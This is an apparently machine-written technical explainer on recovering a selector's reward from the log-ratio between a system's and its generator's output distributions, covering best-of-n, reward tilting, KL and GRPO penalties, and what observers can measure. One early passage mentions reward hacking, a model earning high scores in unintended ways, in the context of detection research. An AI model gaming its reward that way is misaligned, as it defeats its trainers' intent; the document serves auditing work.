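# Recovering a selector's reward by comparing a system's outputs with its generator's

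## Generators, selectors and what an observer can measure

Many AI systems produce an answer in two steps. A generator, usually a language model, proposes candidate answers, and a selector scores them and favours some over others. For example, a chatbot may write sixteen drafts of a reply, run each through a scoring model and show the user only the highest-scoring one.

A selector's reward is the score it gives a candidate. Outsiders often want to know what a system rewards, but often nobody will tell them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that some developers of prominent systems keep most details of their models private. Outsiders must then infer the reward from the system's behaviour. If a certain kind of answer is common in the system's output and rare in the generator's, the selector presumably rewards it. *IR³* (2026)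 applies this idea to language models tuned on human feedback, to detect reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in ways its trainers did not intend. How much of the reward such a comparison reveals depends on how the selector works and on what the observer can measure.

### Two distributions and the ratio between them

Given a prompt x, the generator produces each possible response y with some probability p(y|x). (Papers on the subject usually call p the reference policy or base policy.) The whole system, selector included, returns y with probability q(y|x), the system distribution. The log-ratio compares the two:

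log q(y|x) − log p(y|x)

A log-ratio of zero means that selection has not changed the frequency of y. A positive value means that the system returns y more often than the generator alone would. The average of the log-ratio over the system's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it measures how far selection has moved the system from its generator.

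In a toy example with four possible answers, the generator produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the selector gives them rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The generator's most frequent answer has the lowest reward, and the average reward without selection is 1.

### Best-of-n

The chatbot above follows the best-of-n rule. It draws n candidates independently from the generator, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest reward. With n = 1 the system is just the generator, and a larger n means stronger selection.

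Best-of-n is mostly used at run time to rerank candidates from a trained generator. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each science question many times and a learned scoring model picked one attempt. With compute equivalent to 256 samples, the system scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Anthropic did not include the method in the product it released at the time. The generator can also act as the selector, as in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), where a model checked its own candidates and returned the best. Majority voting, which Anthropic also tried, differs from these methods because an answer's score depends on which other answers the generator happened to produce.

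Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact system distribution. Let F(y|x), the reward quantile, be the probability that a fresh draw from the generator scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y|x) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winning candidate scores no higher than y exactly when all n candidates do, which happens with probability Fⁿ. Subtract the probability that all n fall strictly below y, and what remains is the probability that y itself wins:

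q(y|x) = F(y|x)ⁿ − F⁻(y|x)ⁿ

The formula assumes that there are finitely many possible responses and that no two have the same reward. In the toy case with n = 4, the system returns D if at least one of the four drafts is D, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344. It returns A only if all four drafts are A, which has probability 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026.

Training can also build this kind of selection into a model's weights. Beirami and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 2 fine-tuned their model on best-of-n outputs, and that several groups have since trained new models to imitate a best-of-n system directly. Such a model writes only one draft, but the selector's preferences still affect what it writes.

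### Reward tilting

Reward tilting involves no contest between drafts. It multiplies the generator's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling factor, the sum of p(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses. The positive number β sets the strength of selection. A large β keeps the output distribution close to the generator's, while a small β concentrates it on the responses with the highest reward. At β = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by about 2.72.

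The formula comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a language model so that it earns a high reward, and they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The quantity to maximise is

E_q[r(x,y)] − β · KL(q‖p)

where the first term is the average reward of the system's outputs. Here p is the model as it stood before this stage, typically after supervised fine-tuning on good examples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the penalty matters: it keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Some algebra shows that for any q the objective equals β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of q from the tilted distribution. The first part does not depend on q and the second vanishes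 only when q is the tilted distribution, so tilting is the exact solution. An actual training run takes a limited number of steps with a limited network, and it only approximates that solution.

None of this requires human feedback. In training on verifiable rewards, a program checks whether, for example, a mathematical answer is correct, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the objective has the same form, with only the source of r changed. The exponential form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from the 2000s, which language model researchers largely rediscovered. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the generator as a prior and exp(r/β)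 as the evidence that updates it.

Papers define β differently, so it is easy to misread. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) weights responses by exp(βr), so its β corresponds to 1/β in the formulas above. It also applies tilting without training, by reweighting a pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses a related run-time rule that draws n candidates and picks one at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the reward. Depending on its settings, this rule approximates tilting or becomes ordinary best-of-n.

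For the toy case, the two rules give these system distributions:

| Answer | Reward | Generator | Tilting, β = 1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.026 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.314 | 0.416 |
| D | 3 | 0.1 | 0.427 | 0.344 |

Both rules raise the average reward from 1 to about 2.08, but they produce different systems. Tilting returns D most often, while best-of-4 returns C most often because it can return D only if the generator drafts it. Tilting also stays slightly closer to the generator, with a KL divergence of 0.54 nats compared with 0.59 for best-of-4. This is expected because tilting solves the trade-off exactly.

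### Preferences and identifiability

In training on human feedback the reward usually starts out as a set of comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers then look for a reward function that would account for the choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

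This is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If the toy rewards followed it, people would prefer D to C about 73% of the time and D to A about 95% of the time. An explicit reward model learns to output the reward directly, usually through a linear layer on top of a language model's internal representation. An implicit reward is instead β times the log-ratio of two language models. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) draws the distinction in these terms.

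Adding 100 to all four toy rewards leaves the differences between them unchanged, and so leaves every preference probability unchanged. No number of comparisons could distinguish rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 from rewards of 100, 101, 102 and 103. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if it could be determined from the distributions of observable data, given unlimited data. Reward differences are identifiable from preferences in this sense, but the absolute level of reward is not. For this reason, Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

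Identifiability assumes unlimited data, so a quantity may be identifiable and still be practically impossible to estimate from the few thousand samples an observer can collect.

### What an observer can measure

Casper and colleagues sort access to AI systems into black-box (send inputs, read outputs), grey-box (some internal information, such as sampling probabilities) and white-box (weights, activations and gradients). The categories are slightly different for the log-ratio, because it involves two distributions and an observer may know one much better than the other.

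An observer is in the best position when they have probabilities from both the system and its generator. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone who holds the weights can compute it exactly with a single pass of the text through the model. The log-ratio is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the text. The sampling settings also count as part of the distribution. Under top-k sampling, which permits only the k most likely tokens at each step, a text that contains any other token has probability zero, and its log-ratio may not be finite.

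This kind of access suits training with a KL penalty, where the generator and the system are both networks. It suits reranking poorly, because no single network computes q for a best-of-n system, and the formula for q requires the reward quantile, which an outsider doesn't know.

Commercial services also limit access to probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to models from many providers, 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that answered a test request returned log-probabilities, which covered between 5 and 20 tokens. According to an error message that a user posted in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, the company's reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed services give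 log-probabilities for the tokens they generate but do not score text that the user supplies. The log-ratio needs both probabilities for the same text, so an observer who can score a reply only under the system that wrote it lacks one of them.

Other observers can sample from both distributions but see no probabilities, for instance when they query a product and, separately, the open model on which its provider built it. In this setting, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected outputs from commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and from the weights Meta had released, then tested whether the two sets came from the same distribution. For 11 of 31 endpoints, the test found that they did not. In simulations, it needed only about ten samples per prompt to have a median 77.4% chance of detecting a modified model. But it tests only whether the distributions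 differ overall, and estimating a log-ratio for each individual response requires much more information.

Ordinary users of a closed chatbot see only the system's outputs. They may not even know that a selector exists, because black-box access hides which components make up a system, as Casper and colleagues observe. Someone who sees answer D in 43% of replies cannot tell whether the generator or the selector favours D. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), a paper on robot control, states more generally that behaviour alone does not separate an unknown reference policy from the reward without additional assumptions.

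### Why counting fails for long texts

An observer with samples from both distributions can estimate the ratio by counting. This works well in the toy case. In 10,000 draws from each, D appears about 1,000 times from the generator and about 4,270 times from the tilted system, which gives a ratio of 4.27 and a log-ratio of 1.45.

Counting works only if the same response occurs many times in both samples, and long texts almost never repeat. Gao and colleagues report that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and that outputs for long-form tasks run to around 250 tokens, which allows roughly 10¹²⁷⁷ different texts. This number overstates the problem, because nearly all of those texts are gibberish that no model would write. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) instead calculate the effective number of outputs as the exponential of the distribution's entropy.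 They express it per token as a branching factor, the number of plausible continuations at an average step. The branching factor was between 1.23 and 1.35 on science questions from the MMLU benchmark when the reasoning was written out, and about 2.2 for story writing in models with preference training.

These small branching factors compound with length. Over 250 tokens, a branching factor of 1.23 gives about 3 × 10²² effective outputs, and 2.2 gives more than 10⁸⁴. If all the outputs in the smaller set were equally likely, an observer would need on the order of a hundred billion draws to see a first repeat. Real distributions are uneven, so the likeliest texts recur sooner, but seldom soon enough for an observer to count repeats.

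Cooper and colleagues calculate how many draws it takes to observe events far more probable than a typical long reply, or to estimate their probability. Seeing an outcome of probability 0.01 at least once, with 95% confidence, takes about 300 draws, and reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000. They study memorised text, where such probabilities do occur. For example, Llama 1 13B reproduces one passage of *The Great Gatsby* word for word about one time in seven.

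Short or tightly constrained outputs are an exception. In machine translation, *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) reports that independently drawn samples start with a duplicate rate of about 0.9, so counting outputs may well be enough there. For other outputs, an observer who has only samples must pool evidence across similar texts. Gao and colleagues compare outputs position by position rather than as whole strings, and *IR³* trains a network to pick out the tuned model's response from among several produced by its baseline.

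## Theory: reward tilting gives the reward up to scale and a constant

Suppose an observer knows the generator's distribution p and the system's distribution q exactly, rather than estimating them from samples. If q is a tilted version of p, the observer can invert the tilting formula to recover the selector's reward up to scale and a constant.

### From the reward to the system and back

It takes only a few lines to prove that tilting exactly solves the KL-penalised training objective. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over responses:

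J(q) = Σ q(y) · [r(y) − β·log(q(y)/p(y))]

Because r is the same as β·log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(q) = −β · Σ q(y) · log[q(y) / (p(y)·exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into the tilted distribution, written q* here, and leaves a separate term in log Z:

J(q) = β·log Z − β·KL(q‖q*)

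Only the second term depends on q, so q* is the unique optimum. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) requires that Z be finite and that every candidate q give zero probability to responses that have zero probability under p.

To go back from the system to the reward, take the logarithm of q = p·exp(r/β)/Z and solve for r:

r(x,y) = β·log[q(y|x)/p(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the observer subtracts one response's reward from another's. The difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt is therefore β times the difference in their log-ratios. Direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al.) relies on this cancellation to train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

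In the four-answer example with β = 1, Z is about 4.70 and its logarithm is 1.55. The log-ratios of A, B, C and D are −1.55, −0.55, 0.45 and 1.45. Each exceeds the one before by 1, as the rewards do. Adding 1.55 to all four would restore the original rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, but p and q alone do not determine the 1.55.

### What the inversion leaves open

The constant β·log Z(x) depends on how good the generator already is at the prompt. Suppose a second prompt has the same rewards, but the generator is much better at it and produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8. The tilted system returns D about 95% of the time, so D's log-ratio is only 0.17, compared with 0.45 for C on the first prompt. An observer who compared these two numbers would conclude that C on the first prompt earns more than D on the second, although C earns 2 points and D earns 3. No reward could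 have raised D's log-ratio above log(1/0.8), or 0.22, because the generator already writes D 80% of the time and a probability cannot exceed 1.

An observer can set the constant by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work on explicit reward models set the average reward to zero for every prompt. If the observer does this with the average over the generator's responses, β·log Z equals β·KL(p‖q), which the observer can compute, and the toy rewards are −1, 0, 1 and 2. But this assumes the generator is equally good on every prompt, and someone comparing prompts often wants to find out whether it is.

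The scale is also undetermined, because only r/β enters the formula for q. Rewards of 0, 10, 20 and 30 with β = 10 produce the same system as 0, 1, 2 and 3 with β = 1. This matters if the observer wants to predict human choices. Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the selector's reward, and two responses differ by 1 in log-ratio. People would then prefer the better one 52% of the time if β is 0.1, 73% if it is 1, and almost always if it is 10. The ratios between reward gaps don't depend on β, so D beats C by as much as C beats B whatever β is. If β is the same for every prompt, the observer can also compare the size of gaps on different prompts, but not the reward levels.

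Comparing p and q gives no information about the reward of responses that the generator never produces. If a fifth answer, E, had a reward of 100 and a generator probability of zero, tilting would multiply zero by an enormous number and get zero. The ratio q/p would be 0/0, which is compatible with any reward. An observer who relies on samples has nearly the same problem with very rare responses. A response that the generator writes once in a trillion drafts needs a reward almost 28β above β·log Z to dominate the system's output. Someone who can compute exact probabilities under both p and q does not have this problem with rare responses, because they can score them without waiting for them to appear.

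### The generator as prior, the selector as likelihood

The Bayesian reading makes it easier to see why the constant is missing. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat every response as either acceptable or not, and let exp(r/β) be the probability that response y is acceptable. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, no reward may be above zero, but subtracting a constant from all the rewards achieves this without changing the system. The generator then supplies the prior and the selector the likelihood, and Bayes' rule gives

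P(y | acceptable) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the tilted distribution again, and Z is now the probability that a random draft is acceptable.

A simple selector could follow this recipe literally by taking one draft at a time, accepting it with probability exp(r/β), and otherwise discarding it and drawing another. In the toy example, subtracting 3 from the rewards gives acceptance probabilities of about 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1. The selector accepts 23% of drafts overall, and D makes up 0.1/0.234, or 43%, of the accepted drafts, as in the earlier table.

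An observer who knows the prior and the posterior can work out the likelihood ratio. The odds of D against A are 0.25 in the generator and 5.02 in the system, a 20-fold increase, and the natural logarithm of that factor is the reward difference of 3. But a stricter selector that halved all four acceptance probabilities would produce the same distribution of replies and discard more drafts. The outputs depend only on the relative likelihoods, so the finished replies do not show the absolute level, which affects only the acceptance rate.

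Hard rules fit the same scheme. Korbak, Perez and Buckley give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. The likelihood is 0 for replies with a swear word and 1 for all others. Every permitted reply therefore has the same positive log-ratio, −log Z, and every forbidden reply has a log-ratio of minus infinity.

### Any pair of distributions yields a reward

The calculation so far assumes that q is a tilted version of p and does not test this. Any two distributions p and q that give positive probability to the same responses satisfy the assumption. For any positive β, we can define r as β·log(q/p). Then p·exp(r/β) equals q, so Z equals 1 and q is p tilted by r.

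Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, call this a "secret" reward function and point out that an aligned model has one even if its developers never used an explicit reward. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) states the result for any fine-tuned model and its pre-trained original. Rafailov and colleagues prove the converse, that for a given p and β, every class of equivalent rewards corresponds to some q. Together, these results mean that moving from q to the log-ratio only changes the notation and adds no information about how q came about.

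For example, suppose a provider has no selector and lowers the generator's sampling temperature to 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales. In the toy case, the system now returns A 53% of the time and D only 3%. The log-ratios are 0.29, 0, −0.41 and −1.10. An observer who applied the inversion would infer a selector whose reward is highest for A and lowest for D, but this reward is just the generator's log-probability.

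A log-ratio therefore does not prove that a selector with that reward exists. Evidence for one has to come from outside the pair, such as recorded scores or human judgements that the recovered reward predicts. A theorem by Tan and colleagues illustrates the difference. In a large sample of replies from a tilted system, the average log-probability under the generator plus the average of r/β stays close to a constant, so samples with a higher reward are less probable under the generator. This follows from the definitions for practically any q when r is the secret reward, but it could be false when r is the reward that developers actually trained on. To make the claim for that reward, Tan and colleagues assume that the model matches its tilted target.

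Plain supervised fine-tuning is a harder case because developers raise the probability of demonstrated answers without any component that scores candidates. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that this training still learns an implicit reward. They start from a standard goal in imitation learning, bringing the model's behaviour close to the demonstrator's, and add a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. They then use duality to rewrite this goal as a search for a reward function, with KL-penalised reward maximisation as an inner step. The tilted distribution solves the inner step, so they can replace the reward with a log-ratio. If total variation measures the distance between model and demonstrator, the result is the ordinary fine-tuning objective plus terms that they treat as constant.

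The derivation depends on that choice of distance, since other choices lead to different training objectives. It also assumes that the starting model is already optimal for some initial reward. In the result, the KL penalty contributes nothing to the gradient and β only multiplies the objective, so the scale of this implicit reward is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues take the missing penalty as a reason to fine-tune with a lower learning rate, and report that models trained this way had win rates up to 6 percentage points higher after later preference training. This supports their training advice but is little evidence of whether the demonstrators were following a reward.

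In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for inferring rewards from behaviour, and they extract a reward for each token by comparing the fine-tuned model with a baseline. Further training on this reward produced models that consistently beat the original fine-tuned models on instruction-following benchmarks. This is better evidence than the algebra alone that the log-ratio reflects a real reward, because there would be no reason to expect training on an arbitrary log-ratio to help. People usually choose demonstrations for their quality, so the log-ratio probably captures some of that selection, mixed with the demonstrators' style and formatting.

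The same fine-tuning run also fits a different reward. *GFT* (2026) rewrites the gradient of supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, which is zero for everything except the demonstrated answer. The log-ratio instead gives every response a graded value. Both descriptions are mathematically valid, so "the reward of a fine-tuned model" is defined only relative to a framework.

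### Unfinished training and other penalties

Even when a real selector exists, the inversion is exact only at the optimum. If training stops at another distribution q, β times the log-ratio differs from the true reward by the usual constant and by an error of β·log(q/q*) for each response. Averaged over the system's own outputs, this error is β·KL(q‖q*), which is also the amount by which the training objective falls short of its maximum. Good training therefore keeps the average error small. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves the related result that any method with a comparable trade-off between reward and KL divergence must be close to the optimum in KL divergence. An outsider cannot easily use this as a check, because measuring the trade-off requires the reward.

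The average can also be small when errors on rare responses are large. Suppose the system writes a certain reply once in a thousand times and the optimum would write it once in a million. The inversion overestimates that reply's reward by 6.9β, but the mistake lowers the objective by only about 0.006β, so the training signal to correct it is weak. More training may not help because, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley note, the optimum may lie outside the set of distributions that the network can represent.

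Unfinished training may shrink all the reward gaps in proportion. The observer will then mistake the unfinished training for a larger β, but will lose only the scale. Unfinished training may also change the gaps' relative sizes. If the four-answer system stops at probabilities midway between p and q*, the inversion gives a gap of 0.26 between A and B but 0.72 between C and D, when both should be 1.

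A different penalty changes the formula itself. Many measures of the distance between q and p have the form Σ p·f(q/p), where f is a convex function, and f(u) = u·log u gives KL(q‖p). Giving a response slightly more probability gains its reward r and costs β·f′(q/p), where f′ is the derivative of f. At the optimum the net gain must be equal for all responses, since otherwise moving probability from one to another would improve the objective. This gives

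r(x,y) = β·f′(q(y|x)/p(y|x)) + constant

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, prove this for a class of penalties, provided that p gives every response some probability. For KL(q‖p) the formula reduces to the log-ratio. For the same divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(p‖q), f(u) is −log u and the reward is

r(x,y) = constant − β·p(y|x)/q(y|x)

An observer who used the log-ratio on such a system would get the spacing wrong. The table shows what the log-ratio formula gives for four versions of the toy system, with β = 1 and A set to zero:

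| Answer | Tilted system (correct) | Temperature 0.5, no selector | Training stopped midway | KL(p‖q) penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −0.29 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| C | 2 | −0.69 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| D | 3 | −1.39 | 1.47 | 2.89 |

Some penalties fall outside the theorem. Under a chi-squared penalty, for example, the optimal system may give zero probability to low-reward responses, and the observer then learns only that their rewards were below some threshold. With no penalty, the optimal system in the toy case always returns D. The log-ratio of D is then 2.30 whatever its reward, and the log-ratios of A, B and C are all minus infinity.

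The KL(p‖q) case has practical importance because of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and measures each reward relative to the group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation. Its penalty term is an estimator of KL(q‖p), but Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that its gradient is essentially that of KL(p‖q). (They call this the reverse KL divergence, whereas Wang and colleagues call it the forward one.) For large groups, the distribution at which training settles satisfies

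r(x,y) = r̄(x) + β·σ(x)·[1 − p(y|x)/q(y|x)]

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the system's outputs for that prompt. Because σ differs between prompts, the unit of measurement does too, and the observer can no longer compare even reward gaps across prompts.

For questions with only two possible answers, Vojnovic and Yun find that the final probabilities depend on the generator, on β and on which answer has the higher reward, but not on the size of the gap. At β = 0.04, the default they cite from a Hugging Face training library, the better answer ends up with probability of at least 99.8% if the generator ever produces it, whether its reward is higher by 0.01 points or by 100. Their analysis leaves out the clipping that GRPO applies to large updates, and it describes where training settles, which a real run may not reach. They also show that reweighting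 the penalty and dropping the division by the standard deviation would restore ordinary tilting.

An outsider rarely knows which penalty the developers used, but the penalty affects the ranking of responses within a prompt much less than their spacing. Because f is convex, f′ never decreases, so under any penalty the theorem covers, a response with a higher q/p has a higher reward. The GRPO formula has the same property. The ranking may be wrong if training is unfinished, because a network that has not yet learned to write a rare, high-reward answer may rank it below a mediocre one.

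## Theory: best-of-n gives the ranking, not the reward values

The inversion for reward tilting works because a tilted system's probabilities depend on how large each reward is. A best-of-n selector uses its scores only to pick the highest-scoring of n candidates. An observer who knows p and q exactly can therefore recover how the selector ranks the responses to a prompt, and what share of the generator's drafts each response outranks, but not the reward values.

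### The system distribution depends only on ranks

Recall the formula of Beirami and colleagues for the best-of-n distribution, in which F⁻ counts only strictly lower rewards:

q(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Both quantiles depend only on how the selector ranks the responses and how often the generator writes them, not on the size of the rewards.

Since p(y) is F − F⁻, dividing by it gives the ratio as a sum of n terms:

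q(y)/p(y) = Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)ⁿ⁻¹

Both F and F⁻ rise with the reward, so the ratio rises too. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) uses this factorisation to prove that the log-ratio ranks the responses in the same order as the selector's reward if no two responses tie.

Any single long text has a tiny probability, so F and F⁻ are almost equal and the n terms are too. The log-ratio is then close to

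log n + (n−1)·log F(y)

The formula has this form because any of the n candidates could be y, and the other n−1 must all rank below it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that the formula is exact when rewards vary continuously. For discrete responses, it overstates the log-ratio by about (n−1)·p/(2F). This error is negligible for a paragraph of text, but in the toy case it is 0.15 for D and more for the others.

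### Recovering the quantiles and n

If the observer knows n, they can solve the approximate formula for the quantile:

F(y) ≈ exp[(log-ratio − log n)/(n−1)]

For a best-of-16 system, a log-ratio of 0 corresponds to the 83rd percentile of the generator's drafts, and a log-ratio of 2 to the 95th.

The observer can also work out n. The top-ranked response has F = 1, so its log-ratio is close to log n. If that response is fairly probable, solving the exact formula q = 1 − (1−p)ⁿ for n is more accurate. No response can have a ratio above n, because each of the n terms in the sum is at most 1. Every measured ratio is therefore a lower bound on n, even if the observer never finds the top response. In the toy case with n = 4, D has a ratio of 3.44, which rules out n = 3, and the exact formula gives log(1 − 0.344)/log(1 − 0.1) = 4.

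The observer can test whether a system fits best-of-n, but not whether it fits reward tilting, which fits any pair of distributions. Let Q(y) be the system's total probability for y and everything ranked below it. For a best-of-n system Q is Fⁿ, so log Q/log F should equal n for every response except the top one. In the toy best-of-4 system, this ratio is 4 for A, B and C. In the tilted system it is 2.7, 3.8 and 5.3, so no value of n fits. The result can be less clear. For the provider in the previous section who had no selector and lowered the temperature to 0.5, the ratios are 1.48, 1.49 and 1.49. These are nearly constant, so the main evidence against best-of-n is that n must be a whole number.

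### What the observer cannot recover

At n = 4, the log-ratios of A, B, C and D are −2.75, −0.34, 0.73 and 1.24. The true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, equally spaced, but the gaps between the log-ratios are 2.41, 1.07 and 0.50.

If D's reward rises from 3 to 300, all four probabilities and log-ratios stay the same, because D already ranked highest and still wins exactly when it is among the four drafts. In a tilted system with β = 1, the same change would make the system return D almost every time and push A's log-ratio from −1.55 to about −298. Changing D's reward affects the output of a best-of-4 system only when it moves D past another answer in the ranking. At a reward of 1.5, D would rank below C, and the system would return D 17% of the time instead of 34%.

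The same holds for any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards, such as cubing them, and the transformation may differ from prompt to prompt. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the difference in reward between two answers is large or small. They also cannot compare rewards across prompts, because the log-ratio shows only where an answer falls among this generator's drafts for that prompt. On the second prompt from the previous section, where the generator writes D 80% of the time, C still has a reward of 2, but only 20% of drafts score as low as C or lower. Its log-ratio under best-of-4 is −4.20, compared with 0.73 on the first prompt.

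The distortion is systematic. Suppose the rewards of a generator's drafts follow a bell curve, and consider five responses whose rewards are one standard deviation apart. A tilted system would space their log-ratios evenly. Best-of-16 gives the following:

| Reward, in standard deviations above the generator's mean | Quantile F | Log-ratio | Gap from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −7.62 | – |
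| 1 | 0.841 | 0.18 | 7.81 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.99997 | 2.77 | 0.02 |

Even the ranking can be recovered in full only with unlimited data, and it is hard to estimate at both ends of this table. The best two responses differ by 0.02 in log-ratio, so a small estimation error can reverse them. At the other end, the system returns an average response about 2,000 times less often than the generator does, so someone who collects the system's outputs will rarely see one.

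### Learning the ranking from comparisons

An observer of a best-of-n system usually has to estimate the log-ratio from samples. Pukdee and colleagues study doing this by fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model to pairs of responses, a method developers already use for another purpose. In the simplest version, the "chosen" response in each pair is a best-of-n winner and the "rejected" one is an independent draw from the generator.

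Suppose a pair contains y and y′. Either y was the winner and y′ the fresh draw, which has probability q(y)·p(y′), or the reverse, which has probability q(y′)·p(y). The chance that y was the winner is therefore

q(y)·p(y′) / [q(y)·p(y′) + q(y′)·p(y)]

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two log-ratios, so it has the Bradley–Terry form with the log-ratio as the reward. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fitted reward converges to log(q/p) plus a constant for each prompt. By the factorisation above, this reward gives the same result as the selector in every comparison.

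The fitted probabilities reflect chance in the generator's draws, not uncertainty in the selector. In the toy case, the selector always picks C over A, but the fit gives C a 97% chance of being the winner when the two are paired. In the other 3% of these pairs, A won because all four drafts were A, and the fresh draw happened to be C.

Developers usually take both responses from the same batch of n candidates to avoid generating extra responses. The rejected response is a random one of the other n−1 candidates in best-against-random pairs and the lowest-scoring candidate in best-against-worst pairs. Either way, the chosen response always has the higher reward, so whenever the same two responses are paired, the same one is chosen. A Bradley–Terry model can match a probability of 1 only with an infinite reward gap, so widening the gaps always improves the fit and there is no finite optimum.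 If developers limit the size of the rewards, an optimum exists, but it depends on the limit and the type of model, and no general formula describes it.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the best-against-random fit and the independent version's fit get closer as n grows. For models with bounded rewards (and a convexity condition), the squared difference between the two fits' reward gaps, averaged over the training pairs, is at most a constant divided by n−1. This rate makes sense because an independent draw is equally likely to take any place among n+1 candidates, so it outranks the winner with probability 1/(n+1) if ties are negligible. Only these reversals keep the gaps finite in the independent version, and they become rare as n grows. But the gaps in the log-ratio grow roughly in proportion to n, so a fixed limit on the rewards eventually excludes the log-ratio. The theorem therefore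 shows that the two fits approach each other for large n, but not that either approaches the log-ratio.

Best-against-worst pairs converge to a different quantity, the log-ratio between the best-of-n and worst-of-n distributions. This also preserves the ranking, but it is not a comparison with the generator. The error is at most a constant times ρⁿ, where the proof sets ρ to 1 minus the generator's probability of either the best or the worst response, whichever is less likely. This bound eventually falls much faster than 1/(n−1), but it falls slowly at first if either response is rare. In the toy case ρ is 0.9, but if the rarer response has a probability of one in a billion, ρⁿ takes about 700 million candidates to fall by half. The proof relies on having enough candidates that nearly every pair consists of the single best and the single worst response. Two fits that agree on that pair may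 still differ on the responses in between.

A similar problem affects the independent version. A larger n widens the gaps between responses, which makes each comparison more informative, but it also concentrates the winners at the top, so the data contain few comparisons among the rest. In a synthetic test where Pukdee and colleagues knew the true reward, a larger n gave a more accurate ranking when comparisons were scarce. With 8,192 or more comparisons, n = 2 did at least as well as any larger n, and with 131,072 it was up to 10 percent more accurate than n = 8. When they used responses from Llama 3.1 8B and an existing reward model as the selector, a larger n again helped on small datasets, but they found no reversal on larger ones. In that test, 2,048 best-of-16 comparisons gave the same accuracy as 8,192 best-of-2 comparisons but required generating twice as many responses.

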